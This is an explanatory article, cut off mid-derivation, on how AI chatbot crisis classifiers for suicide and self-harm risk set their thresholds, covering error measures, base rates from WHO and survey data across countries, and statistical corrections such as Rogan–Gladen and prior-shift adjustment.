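# Setting Crisis-Detection Thresholds Across Countries, Languages and Ways of Expressing Distress

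## What a crisis classifier does and what its threshold decides

A crisis classifier is a model that scores a message or conversation for signs of suicide or self-harm risk. Several companies that offer AI chatbots run one alongside the chatbot. When the score reaches a set value, called the threshold, the service responds, for example by showing a helpline number or stopping the chatbot from answering. A lower threshold means the service misses fewer people who are at risk but responds to more people who are not.

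Millions of people use chatbots as a stand-in for mental health support, according to *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI. The primer also cites a World Health Organization figure that 73% of people who die by suicide live in low- and middle-income countries, but it covers only English and mostly the United States, because the prominent AI companies and most of the research are there. A company that tunes one threshold on American conversations and applies it everywhere has also chosen the threshold for users in Lagos and Osaka, possibly without realizing it.

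### One message through a deployed system

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published enough about its system to trace how it handles a message. Suppose a user in Manchester, well into a conversation about a lost job, writes that their family would be better off without them. Claude writes a reply, and a separate classifier scans the conversation. *Protecting the well-being of our users*, a December 2025 Anthropic post, describes the classifier as a small AI model that looks for moments when further resources could help. If it scores the conversation 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.5, a banner appears on Claude.ai, pointing the user to a trained person by chat or phone. ThroughLine, which maintains a network of helplines in more than 170 countries, supplies the listings, and the user's location determines which ones appear: the Samaritans in Britain, the 988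 Lifeline in the United States and Canada, and Life Link in Japan. If the score were 0.48, the user would see Claude's reply but no banner.

The two numbers in that story are invented. Anthropic gives no score or threshold in the post, its help page or its formal protocol.

The classifier flags possible suicidal ideation, the clinical term for thoughts of suicide, as well as fictional scenarios that centre on suicide or self-harm. In an undated protocol on suicidal ideation and self-harm, Anthropic also includes people who want advice on helping somebody else in distress. The classifier may therefore be working as intended when a novelist or a worried sister sees the banner.

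The arrangement has changed little since December 2025. Anthropic's current help page, *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, still attributes the banner to a detection system separate from Claude. The main addition is that the banner now directs users to a short digital safety plan from the nonprofit Koko as well as to helplines. In the plan, users write down their own warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. If users dismiss the banner, it does not reappear for about two hours. Ignoring it has no effect on their account, and neither Koko nor the helplines receive the conversation. When Common Sense Media (2026), an American group that reviews technology for families, tested Claude with accounts posing as teenagers, crisis resources appeared when testers signalled crisis or self-harm, with an option to call or text 988 directly. In an August 2026 statement included in Axios' *Study: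 Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026), Anthropic still listed classifiers that "recognize signs of crisis" among its safeguards.

It is harder to say how well the classifier works, because the numbers Anthropic publishes measure something else. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a technical report released with the model, Anthropic reports that on Claude.ai the model responded harmlessly to 100% of single messages posing potential risk. That score measures Claude's replies with the additional production safeguards switched off. It does not measure the share of at-risk users who get a banner, which depends on the classifier, a separate component.

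The banner does seem to make a difference by itself. In *Announcing Transluce's Mental Health Evaluation* (2026), Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, compared consumer chatbot apps with the same companies' models as software developers access them. It found that the apps were not generally safer, apart from their resource banners. Anthropic's own tests are slightly at odds with this. In multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately 60% of the time without the standing instructions it receives on Claude.ai and 94% of the time with them. Both findings can be true, because Transluce was generalising across several developers and grading different behaviours.

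What happens after a flag differs between companies. According to Saltz and Leibowicz's summary of policies as of February 2026, Google's Gemini redirects a user to crisis resources without continuing the conversation when a prompt looks highly likely to concern suicide or self-harm. A false alarm therefore leaves the user without an answer, whereas on Claude.ai it means an extra click. Anthropic tells users that it would rather offer support nobody needed than miss someone who could use it. That preference supports a low threshold, but the case would be weaker if the action were more disruptive. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that cutting off a conversation may itself harm a person in crisis, so even a correct flag can do damage when the response is a bad one.

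### The measures, from 1,000 invented conversations

Suppose clinicians read 1,000 conversations and judge that 20 of them show suicide risk. Their judgements are the reference labels, the standard for scoring the classifier. With the threshold at 0.5, the results look like this:

| | Risk present | No risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

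Recall, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of true risk cases that the system flags (16 of 20, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of conversations without risk that it flags (49 of 980, or 5%). Medical papers usually give its complement, specificity, which is 95% here. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged conversations that are true risk cases (16 of 65, or about 25%). The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all conversations that are true risk cases (20 of 1,000, or 2%).

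Recall depends only on the "risk present" column, and the false-positive rate only on the "no risk" column. Precision is calculated from the top row, which includes cases from both columns, so it also depends on how many of the conversations involved risk. Accuracy is close to useless here because a classifier that never flagged anything would be right about 98% of these conversations.

The example uses a base rate of 2% so that the counts are whole numbers. Real base rates are probably much lower. OpenAI has said that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have chats with signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*.

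Now keep the classifier and the conversations as they are and move only the threshold.

| Threshold | Risk cases flagged | Risk cases missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 4 | 49 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 19 | 1 | 147 | 11% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 finds six more people at risk and adds 39 false alarms, between six and seven for each person found. Lowering it again to 0.3 finds three more people and adds 98 false alarms, about 33 for each person. This pattern is usual because the clearest cases score highest, and the remaining ones look increasingly like ordinary conversation. Whether finding three more people justifies 98 needless banners depends on how those banners affect the people who see them, which the table doesn't show. Most people would accept the extra false alarms if each flag only displayed a dismissible banner,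 but far fewer would if it sent the police to someone's home.

A classifier is well calibrated when its scores, read as probabilities, match observed frequencies. For example, about 40 of every 100 conversations that score 0.4 should be true risk cases. The invented classifier is badly calibrated. It scores 101 conversations between 0.3 and 0.5, and at least 30 of them should be risk cases, but only three are. Half of the conversations that score 0.8 or above are risk cases, when at least four-fifths should be. The classifier still ranks conversations sensibly, because the share of true risk cases rises with the score.

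A classifier can therefore rank conversations well by risk even if its scores are poor estimates of probability, so a score of 0.5 need not mean that a crisis is more likely than not. The same score can also reflect different levels of risk in different languages. If Korean conversations tend to score lower than English ones at the same level of risk, a single threshold in effect requires a higher level of risk to flag a Korean conversation.

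### Detection and prediction

A crisis classifier detects risk that someone is expressing now. A large medical literature covers a different task, predicting whether a person will later attempt or die by suicide. The two tasks share a vocabulary, and people often apply evidence about one to the other.

Detection and prediction differ in what counts as the right answer. For detection, it is a trained reader's judgment of whether the same conversation expresses suicidal thinking, while for prediction it is a later hospital record or death certificate. A man who tells a chatbot that he wants to die, and who is alive and recovering two years later, is a true positive for a detector and a false positive for a predictor. Most people who voice such thoughts are in his position. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, who estimated that three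 or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years.

Predictions can therefore have low precision even when an algorithm has reasonable sensitivity and specificity. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, a 2025 meta-analysis, pooled 53 studies that predicted suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. Sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82% and specificity from 91% to 95%, close to the figures for the invented classifier above. Precision was only 6% to 17% at the studies' own base rates. For populations where the outcome is rare, the meta-analysis assumed a likelihood ratio of 10, meaning that a positive result is ten times as likely in someone who later has the outcome as in someone who does not. Precision then fell to 0.1%, which implies a base rate of roughly one in 10,000.

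That 0.1% does not show that nearly every flag is wrong, though critics of crisis banners could cite it as proof. The banner responds to what a person has just written and makes no forecast, so helping someone in distress who would have survived anyway is not a mistake. The opposite error, at least as tempting for a company, is to treat high recall against clinicians' labels as proof that the classifier finds the people who will die. High recall shows only that it finds people who express suicidal thoughts, and some of those who die never mention the subject. Saltz and Leibowicz note that past attempts and past self-harm are the strongest predictors, and most AI systems have no access to that history.

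The low precision of prediction limits what a company can justify doing after a flag. A company needs only evidence of present distress to offer a phone number, but a forcible intervention generally rests on a belief about what the person is about to do. A text score is much weaker evidence for that belief than for present distress.

### Which level of risk counts as positive

The 20 risk cases in the table depend on where the clinicians drew their line. Clinicians commonly grade suicidal thinking with the Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale, an American instrument that now exists in more than 100 country-specific languages. *Instruments to assess suicide risk*, a systematic review, lists its five levels of ideation:

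1. a wish to be dead
2. non-specific active suicidal thoughts
3. suicidal thoughts that include a method
4. suicidal intent
5. suicidal intent with a plan

Separate parts of the scale record how intense the thoughts are and what the person has actually done.

Researchers can set the threshold for a positive case at any of these levels, and their choices differ. A Korean validation study, *Assessment of acute and non-acute suicide crisis symptoms*, counts level 4 and above as high risk. A chat service that wants to reach people early might set the threshold at level 1.

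Suppose the 20 conversations all reach level 1, but only four reach level 4, and all four are among the 65 that the classifier flagged. Under the stricter definition, which counts only level 4, recall rises from 80% to 100%, precision drops from 25% to 6%, and the base rate drops from 2% to 0.4%. Two published recall figures, one for Korean and one for English, could therefore differ by 20 points solely because they used different definitions.

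The scale does not cover everything a service may want to flag. Anthropic's classifier is meant to respond to dark fiction and to questions about a friend, which may involve no suicidal thinking by the user. Those flags would all count as false alarms under the Columbia levels, even though they are correct by Anthropic's own description. A person's level can also change. Saltz and Leibowicz stress that people can move toward crisis and back toward stability within a single conversation, so one label for the whole conversation may hide the point when the person was closest to crisis.

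### What differs between populations

A Columbia level grades a suicidal thought, but people express the same thought in very different words. Some mention suicide directly, while others use indirect expression, a sign of suicidal thinking that does not mention death, suicide or self-harm, such as the Manchester user's remark about the family. In its own tests of Claude's replies, Anthropic classes indirect expressions of distress as "ambiguous", along with fiction and research.

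Culture adds to the difficulty. An idiom of distress is a way of expressing suffering that members of a cultural group share and understand. For example, Shona speakers in Zimbabwe may describe a troubled state as *kufungisisa*, which literally means "thinking too much" and sounds like a habit in English.

Three things vary between the populations that a single threshold serves. Base rates vary, so precision varies too, even where recall and the false-positive rate are the same. Expression also varies, which changes the scores themselves. A classifier trained on few examples of how a community expresses despair will give that community's risk cases lower scores and miss more of them. Finally, the consequences of a flag vary. The same banner may lead to a well-staffed helpline in the user's own language or to one where the user can't easily communicate with the staff, and some people avoid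 helplines because they fear being committed to a psychiatric hospital.

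## Which base rate matters for a classifier

A company setting thresholds for Lagos and Osaka needs to estimate how often users in each place express suicidal thoughts, because this base rate helps determine where the threshold should go. The easiest figure to find is the national suicide rate. Our World in Data's *Suicide rate, 2000 to 2021*, which uses World Health Organization (WHO) estimates, gives 8.9 deaths per 100,000 people for Nigeria in 2021 and 14.7 for Japan. Japan's rate is about 65% higher, but these rates count deaths, so expressions of suicidal thoughts may not differ by the same amount.

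A country's suicide rate counts deaths, but a crisis classifier looks for living people who express risk. How often they appear in its input depends on how many people in the country have suicidal thoughts, how many of those people use the service, and how often they mention the thoughts in a chat. The suicide rate could still be a rough guide if it rose and fell with all three, but the available evidence indicates that it does not.

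### Deaths

WHO's worldwide suicide rate for 2021, adjusted for age structure, is 8.9 deaths per 100,000 people. UN News' *‘Shift the narrative’ on suicide to prevent loss of 720,000 lives annually* (2025) gives regional figures of 4.0 for the Eastern Mediterranean, 7.5 for the Western Pacific, 10.1 for both Europe and South-East Asia, and 11.5 for Africa. Rates vary far more between countries, from below 1 in Egypt, Jordan and Oman to 20.6 in South Korea and 37.4 in Lesotho.

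Many of those country figures come from models. According to WHO's *Suicide data*, WHO made estimates for 183 member states, but only 86 register deaths well enough for a direct calculation. The other 97 account for about 61% of the world's suicides. Most of the gap in registration is in poorer countries. Countries with good registration account for 99.6% of estimated suicides in the high-income group but only 16.3% in the low- and middle-income group.

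A country's modelled suicide rate can change sharply just because the estimation methods change. A 2019 WHO report put Lesotho's rate at 87.5, which news outlets called the highest in the world. WHO's 2025 estimates, which used revised methods, put it at 36.7. Tau (2025), in *Does Lesotho really have the ‘highest suicide rate in the world’?*, quotes WHO's warning against reading such differences as trends over time. A company that had taken Lesotho's base rate from WHO would have had to cut it by more than half, even if its users and their messages had stayed the same.

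Registration also misses some suicides. Officials record these most often as deaths of undetermined intent, and sometimes as accidents, homicides or deaths from unknown causes. *How many people die by suicide each year?* (Meda, Angelozzi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies covering 71 countries and pooled 14 of them to estimate that 17.9% of suicides worldwide go unreported (95% confidence interval 10.9% to 28.1%). The share was 11.5% in high-income countries and 34.9% in countries with incomplete registration, such as India and China.

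Recording practice can differ even within one coroner's office. Meda and colleagues describe two reviews of a coroner's files in South Yorkshire. Cooper and Milroy judged that 39.7% of the suicides in cases from 1985 to 1991 had not received a suicide verdict. Sampson and Rutty put the share at 21% for the following years.

Meda and colleagues apply their rates to WHO's 727,000 deaths and get an annual total of about 1 million. I put less weight on that total than on the percentages.

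The pooled studies cover only 12 countries or regions, and the calculation assumes that all countries with similar data quality miss the same share. WHO's estimates already include some adjustment for missing deaths, so the correction may count some of them twice.

Even the largest of these corrections would not make deaths a usable base rate. If a country's records miss 34.9% of suicides, the true rate is about one and a half times the recorded one. That correction would raise Oman's rate from 0.9 to 1.4 per 100,000, but suicidal thoughts are thousands of times more common than that.

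### Suicidal thoughts in the population

Interviewers for WHO's World Mental Health surveys asked 84,850 adults in 17 countries about suicidal thoughts, plans and attempts. They visited people at home and listed the sensitive experiences in a booklet, so that respondents could refer to each one by letter instead of saying it aloud. In the results, published in 2008, 9.2% of respondents had had suicidal thoughts at some point in their lives, 3.1% had made a plan and 2.7% had made an attempt. The share who had had suicidal thoughts ranged from 3.0% to 15.9% across high-income countries and from 3.1% to 12.4% across low- and middle-income ones, so a country's income is a poor guide to its rate.

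The highest of these national figures is about five times the lowest. In the same 17 countries, suicide rates in 2000 ranged from 1.0 per 100,000 in Lebanon to 30.8 in Ukraine, a thirtyfold difference. A company that scaled its base rates by suicide deaths would therefore probably exaggerate the differences between countries. The comparison is rough, because in China and Japan the surveys covered only certain cities, and people in some countries may have been less willing to answer honestly.

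Suicide death rates can also rank groups in the wrong order for suicidal thoughts. Men died by suicide at more than twice the rate of women in 2021, 12.3 against 5.6 per 100,000, according to *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts*, a summary by the International Association for Suicide Prevention. Yet in the World Mental Health surveys, women had about 1.4 times men's odds of developing suicidal thoughts.

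The same thing happens between neighbouring countries. Khalaf, Al Yazeedi and Alsharawneh (2026), in *Cross-national comparisons of adolescent mental health and suicidality in the Middle East*, analysed anonymous school surveys of 90,573 students aged 11 to 18 in 12 countries. Overall, 16.3% said they had seriously considered attempting suicide in the past 12 months. Here are six of the countries beside their recorded death rates:

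| Country | Students reporting suicidal thoughts in the past year | Suicide deaths per 100,000 people, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Oman | 22.0% | 0.9 |
| Tunisia | 21.0% | 1.8 |
| Iraq | 17.4% | 3.8 |
| Jordan | 16.6% | 0.7 |
| Bahrain | 13.6% | 4.2 |
| United Arab Emirates | 13.3% | 1.7 |

The article's text gives a much lower figure for Tunisia, 4.2%, which conflicts with the article's own table. This looks like a slip, because 4.2% is Tunisia's share of all the students who reported suicidal thoughts across the 12 countries (591 of 14,102), not the rate among Tunisian students.

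Oman has the highest share of students with suicidal thoughts and one of the lowest suicide death rates, while Bahrain is close to the reverse. The surveys covered only teenagers at school between 2004 and 2017, whereas the death rates cover all ages in 2021, so the mismatch doesn't prove that these countries hide suicides.

Some evidence suggests that suicides are under-reported, though. Meda and colleagues describe a comparison by Pritchard and colleagues, who treated a country's figures as doubtful if accidental and undetermined deaths outnumbered suicides by more than two to one. Of 21 predominantly Islamic countries, 19 exceeded that ratio. The test is crude because a country with many genuine accidents would also fail it. Other explanations are that few of these teenagers go on to die by suicide, or that students in different countries understood the question differently. Whichever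 explanation is right, a company could not have guessed the first column from the second.

Surveys of suicidal thoughts are closer to what a classifier needs, but they cover much longer periods. A woman who thought about suicide at 19 and is now 45 counts towards a lifetime figure, though she may never mention it to a chatbot. Even a 12-month figure is a poor guide to a single week. People also conceal suicidal thoughts from interviewers, so these figures are probably too low.

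### The people who use the service

A chatbot's users are not a random sample of the population, and their ages alone could make a large difference to the base rate. In the World Mental Health surveys, the odds of developing suicidal thoughts were 9.5 times as high for adults aged 18 to 34 as for people aged 65 and over, although some older people may have forgotten early episodes. If a service is popular with students in one country and with office workers of all ages in another, its base rates could be quite different even if the national rates were identical.

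People's reasons for using a chatbot also matter. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) combines an analysis of Reddit posts with a survey of 202 people who had recently had mental health problems. They had most often turned to AI because they feared that telling another person would burden people they loved, lead to judgment, or set off consequences they couldn't control. If this is true more widely, chatbots may attract people who keep quiet elsewhere, and a country where few people admit to suicidal thoughts in a survey could still produce many chatbot conversations about them. This is only a possibility, because a survey of people with mental health problems cannot show what share of all chatbot users they make up.

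Using language models for mental health purposes is common, at least in the United States. Stanford SPIRALS's policy brief *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support* cites a finding that 24% of a representative sample of 2,000 adults had done so. Most of these users were presumably not suicidal.

The base rate also depends on what the product is for. Wysa, which makes a mental health app, examined 19,950 of its users and found that 5.2% had a crisis instance in one year. In 82% of those instances, according to Wysa's *The Role of AI in Mental Health Crises*, the app's AI detected possible risk and asked the user to confirm thoughts of self-harm or suicide. In the other 18%, users selected the crisis option themselves. The count excludes people whom the AI missed and who did not come forward.

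*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. The study used a language model to flag sessions that might involve suicidal thoughts or self-injury. The published error rate implies that the model flagged roughly 790 sessions, or about 4%. This is an alert rate, because clinicians did not check every flag. The sample also included only users who had agreed to share their data. It would be a mistake to apply a figure like this to a chatbot that people mostly use for homework and email.

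### Conversations that express risk

Some users with suicidal thoughts never mention them to the chatbot, and others return to the subject every day. The link between people and conversations can be written as a formula for one week:

base rate of conversations = (*p* × *d* × *k*) ÷ *n*

Here *p* is the share of users who have suicidal thoughts that week, *d* is the share of those users who express them to the chatbot, *k* is the average number of conversations in which they do so, and *n* is the average number of conversations per user across all users.

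Suppose that in one country 2% of users have suicidal thoughts in a given week, 10% of them tell the chatbot, each in two conversations, and the average user has ten conversations that week. The base rate of conversations that express suicidal thoughts is then 0.02 × 0.10 × 2 ÷ 10, or 0.04%. In a second country only 1% of users have such thoughts, but 30% of them tell the chatbot, again in two conversations each, and the average user has five conversations. The base rate there is 0.12%, three times as high, even though suicidal thoughts are half as common among users.

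No company seems to have published these quantities country by country. The best public estimates for a general chatbot are in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations containing explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. Both figures are for ChatGPT as a whole, and OpenAI warns that they may change materially as its definitions and methods develop.

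The first figure equals 150 of every 100,000 users in a week. That is nearly 900 times WHO's worldwide suicide rate, which works out to about 0.17 deaths per 100,000 people in a week.

OpenAI's two figures count different things, so they can't be combined to estimate how many messages each person at risk sends. If 10,000 users each sent 20 messages in a week, then at OpenAI's rates 15 users would show explicit signs of planning or intent, and 100 of the 200,000 messages would contain indicators of suicidal thinking. Dividing 100 by 15 gives six or seven messages per person, but the 100 messages also include implicit signs and thoughts without any plan, and many could come from people outside the group of 15. Neither figure gives the share of conversations that contain such signs, which a company needs if its classifier scores whole conversations.

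The published figures differ in almost every respect:

| Source | Figure | Share of | Period | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.15% | Active users | One week | Explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent |
| OpenAI | 0.05% | Messages | Not stated | Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent |
| Wysa | 5.2% | Users of a mental health app | One year | A crisis that the user confirmed or selected |
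| Stamatis and colleagues | About 4% | Conversations with a mental health chatbot | Samples from two months | A language model's flag for suicidal thoughts or self-injury |

Wysa's figure is about 35 times OpenAI's figure for users, but it is unclear how much of the gap comes from differences between their users and how much from Wysa counting over a year and OpenAI over a week.

### Estimating the base rate from the alert rate

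A company that lacks a published figure for a language such as Korean can look at its own traffic. It knows the alert rate, the share of conversations its classifier flags, but some of those flags are false alarms and some risk cases go unflagged. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a standard correction for such errors in medical screening tests.

The alert rate has two parts. Risk cases contribute the base rate multiplied by recall, and all other conversations contribute their share multiplied by the false-positive rate, which is one minus specificity:

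alert rate = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the base rate gives the Rogan–Gladen formula:

base rate = (alert rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

Suppose the classifier flags 1.05% of conversations and has 90% recall and 99% specificity. The numerator is 0.0105 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.0005 and the denominator is 0.90 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.89, so the estimated base rate is 0.056%. In a million conversations, the classifier would flag 10,500, of which about 9,994 would be false alarms and 506 would be true risk cases.

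The estimate depends heavily on the specificity:

| Specificity | Estimated base rate | Risk cases per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 98.95% | 0% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.056% | 562 |
| 99.05% | 0.11% | 1,123 |
| 99.5% | 0.61% | 6,145 |

Raising specificity from 99% to 99.05% doubles the estimate. Lowering it to 98.95% reduces the estimate to zero, and any lower specificity gives a negative base rate, which is a sign that at least one of the inputs is wrong. Recall affects the estimate much less. With specificity at 99%, lowering recall from 90% to 80% raises the estimate only from 0.056% to 0.063%.

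Nearly all conversations involve no risk, so a tiny error in the false-positive rate produces as many flags as all the real cases. OpenAI does not publish the alert rate or error rates behind its estimate of 0.05% of messages, so outsiders cannot judge how sensitive that estimate is to such errors.

A company would need about 152,000 labelled conversations without risk in each language to estimate specificity to within 0.05 percentage points with 95% confidence. With 10,000, the margin is about 0.2 points, and the base rate in the example could be anything from zero to 0.28%. The labelled conversations also have to resemble ordinary traffic, and test sets often don't. OpenAI, for example, picks difficult cases for its evaluations of ChatGPT's replies and says that the error rates do not represent average use.

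Comparing alert rates between languages is therefore risky. Suppose the classifier flags 1.05% of English conversations and 1.15% of Korean ones. Risk could be more common in Korean, but the difference could also arise with identical base rates of 0.056% if specificity were 99% in English and 98.9% in Korean. If recall in Korean were only 50%, with everything else as in English, the Korean alert rate would be 1.03% instead of 1.05%, and few people watching a dashboard would notice this serious failure.

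There is a cheaper way to estimate the base rate, which is to have trained readers check a random sample of the flagged conversations. This measures precision directly and removes the need for a separate estimate of specificity:

base rate = alert rate × precision ÷ recall

If readers find 48 true risk cases among 1,000 flagged conversations, precision is 4.8%, and the estimated base rate is again 0.056%. Allowing for sampling error, the range is roughly 0.04% to 0.07%, far narrower than the range from labelling 10,000 conversations with the other method.

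The weak point is now recall. If recall is actually 45% and the company assumes 90%, the real base rate is twice the estimate, and reviewing the flagged conversations won't reveal the error. Finding it requires looking for risk among the conversations that the classifier did not flag. Stamatis and colleagues did this by running their language-model judge over the same sessions and asking clinical psychologists to review those that the judge had flagged and the classifier had not. The psychologists found three conversations with a risk of self-injury in which the user had received no crisis resources. They did not review cases that both the judge and the classifier missed, so Stamatis and colleagues call their error rate a lower bound.

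## How base rates and error costs determine the threshold

Suppose a company estimates that 0.05% of its Korean conversations involve risk. To set a threshold, it must also decide how many false alarms it would accept to avoid missing one person at risk. Decision theory offers a simple rule for combining these two numbers.

### The cost rule

Take one conversation, and call the probability that it is a true risk case *p*. If the service flags it, the only possible error is a false alarm, which has probability 1 − *p* and does an amount of harm C_FP. If the service does not flag it, the only possible error is a missed case, which has probability *p* and does harm C_FN. The expected harm is (1 − *p*) × C_FP with a flag and *p* × C_FN without one, so flagging is at least as good when

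*p* × C_FN ≥ (1 − *p*) × C_FP

Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p* ≥ C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed case does 200 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 201, or about 0.5%. The service should then flag a conversation even when there is a 99.5% chance that it involves no risk. Similarly, Elkan (2001) explains in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that a bank can be right to refuse a large credit card transaction that is probably legitimate, because it would lose so much if the transaction were fraudulent.

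Only the ratio of the two harms matters, since doubling both leaves the threshold where it was. A company therefore needs to decide how many false alarms would be as bad as one missed case, but it doesn't need to put a value on a crisis. Leaving the threshold at 0.5 implies a ratio of one to one, because 0.5 is the right threshold only when the two errors are equally bad. Elkan notes that standard learning methods, which aim for the highest accuracy, have the 0.5 threshold built in.

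Both harms are differences between flagging a conversation and not flagging it. C_FN is the harm to a person at risk when the service does not flag the conversation, minus the harm to the same person when it does. If the banner could have prevented only a small part of the harm of a crisis, a company that counted all of that harm in C_FN would set its threshold too low.

Elkan found a similar accounting error in a public dataset on German bank loans. Its cost table assigns a cost of 0 to refusing a bad customer and 1 to refusing a good one, although the bank has the same amount of money after either refusal. The table mixes two baselines, counting lost profit in one entry and lost principal in another.

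If the response to a flag does people in crisis more harm than good, C_FN is negative and the service should never flag anyone.

### The same rule, written for the evidence

A calibrated probability already includes the base rate, so the cost rule has no separate term for it. We can see the base rate's effect by separating *p* into what the company knew before reading the conversation and what the conversation adds.

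This is easiest with odds, which are a probability divided by its complement. Before anyone reads the conversation, the odds of risk are π ÷ (1 − π), where π is the base rate. Bayes' rule says that the odds afterwards equal the odds before multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the text is in a risk case than in a case without risk. In terms of odds, the cost rule is to flag when the odds afterwards are at least C_FP ÷ C_FN. Putting the two together gives

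likelihood ratio ≥ (C_FP ÷ C_FN) × (1 − π) ÷ π

At a base rate of 0.05%, the prior odds of a crisis are 1 to 1,999. If one missed case is as bad as 200 false alarms, flagging is justified only when the likelihood ratio reaches 1,999 ÷ 200, or about 10. At a base rate of 0.01%, the ratio must reach about 50.

Suppose two users in different countries write the same sentence, and in both countries it is 20 times as common in risk cases as in other conversations. Where the base rate is 0.05%, the sentence raises the probability of risk to 1.0%, which is above the 0.5% threshold, so the service should show a banner. Where the base rate is 0.01%, the sentence raises the probability to only 0.2%, so the service should not show one. The sentence is equally strong evidence in both countries, but risk was less likely in the second before the user wrote it.

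### Correcting scores for a new base rate

Developers seldom train a classifier on data whose base rate matches real use. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) notes that they often deliberately train medical models on more balanced samples. A classifier trained on equal numbers of risk cases and ordinary conversations will give scores that are far too high for real traffic, even if they were perfectly calibrated on the training sample.

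Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, set out the standard correction. With two classes, it amounts to multiplying the odds by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old:

new odds = old odds × [π_new ÷ (1 − π_new)] ÷ [π_old ÷ (1 − π_old)]

A score of 0.99 from a classifier trained on a balanced sample corresponds to odds of 99 to 1. The prior odds are 1 in the training sample and 1 ÷ 1,999 at a base rate of 0.05%. The corrected odds are therefore 99 ÷ 1,999, or about 0.0495, which is a probability of 4.7%. The table gives the corrected probability for other scores and base rates.

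| Score from balanced training | Base rate 0.15% | Base rate 0.05% | Base rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.15% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| 0.90 | 1.3% | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 13% | 4.7% | 0.98% |
| 0.999 | 60% | 33% | 9.1% |

With a probability threshold of 0.5%, a conversation that scores 0.90 should be flagged only in the first column. For the three base rates, that threshold corresponds to scores of about 0.77, 0.91 and 0.98 from the balanced classifier.

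This works even if the classifier is poorly calibrated at some scores. Flores and colleagues point out that a decision at one threshold requires only that each score fall on the same side of the threshold as the actual probability. A company that is unsure of its base rate needs good calibration over a wider band of scores. In this example, the band would run from about 0.77 to 0.98 on the balanced scale, and calibration errors at 0.2 would not affect decisions.

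The correction assumes label shift, meaning that the base rate changes but cases with and without risk each look the same as before. Saerens and colleagues explain that developers may therefore choose how many training examples of each class to include, but must not select examples within a class by their content.

Test sets can easily break that condition. For *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) collected 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people in crisis. A psychiatrist rated 335 of them (65%) at the two most severe of four levels. A classifier whose flags had a likelihood ratio of 10 for those severe posts would have a precision of 95% on this collection, and correcting for a base rate of 0.05% would reduce that to 0.5%. But the corrected figure would still be unreliable, because the less severe posts also came from a crisis forum and do not resemble ordinary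 chatbot traffic, such as requests for recipes and homework help. Krishnan and colleagues warn against using their mix of posts to project precision in deployment.

Label shift is plausible when the condition produces the evidence, as in diagnosis, where a person's suicidal thoughts affect what they write. The share of people with the condition can then vary between countries while the condition shows itself in the same way. In forecasting, the evidence comes before the outcome, and Flores and colleagues say that forecasters assume the same evidence implies the same probability everywhere. If that is true, a probability carries over to the new population unchanged, and correcting it for label shift would introduce an error.

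Detecting expressed distress is closer to diagnosis, so the correction is a reasonable starting point. The correction fails where people express the same thoughts less directly, because the cases that involve risk then look different too.

When the new base rate is unknown, Saerens and colleagues estimate it from the unlabelled scores. They start with the training base rate, correct every score, use the average corrected score as the new estimate, and repeat until the estimate settles. They compared this with an older method that is the same as the Rogan–Gladen formula when there are two classes.

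In one test, they trained a neural network on balanced artificial data and applied it to data with a true base rate of 10%. Their method estimated the base rate at 14.7%, and the older method estimated it at 18.1%. Correcting the network's scores with the 14.7% estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% they got by using the true base rate. On medical data, accuracy rose from 67.4% to 76.3% for diabetes and from 68.0% to 75.7% for liver disorders, but only from 91.3% to 92.0% for breast cancer.

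These results are encouraging for ordinary medical problems, but provide little evidence about suicide risk. The lowest base rate in the tests was 10%, which is 200 times 0.05%. An overestimate of 4.7 percentage points is tolerable at 10%, but at 0.05% it would make risk look almost 100 times as common as it is.

### Three countries with one rule

An invented example shows how the rule affects recall. A classifier gives every conversation a raw score. Scores for conversations without risk are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Scores for risk cases have the same distribution, but with mean 3. Both distributions are identical in three countries, so label shift holds exactly and only the base rates differ. In all three, the company treats a missed case as 200 times as bad as a false alarm.

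The likelihood ratio of a score *s* is the height of the risk curve at *s* divided by the height of the other curve, which works out as e^(3*s* − 4.5). Setting this equal to the required likelihood ratio and solving for *s* gives

score threshold = (ln(required likelihood ratio) + 4.5) ÷ 3

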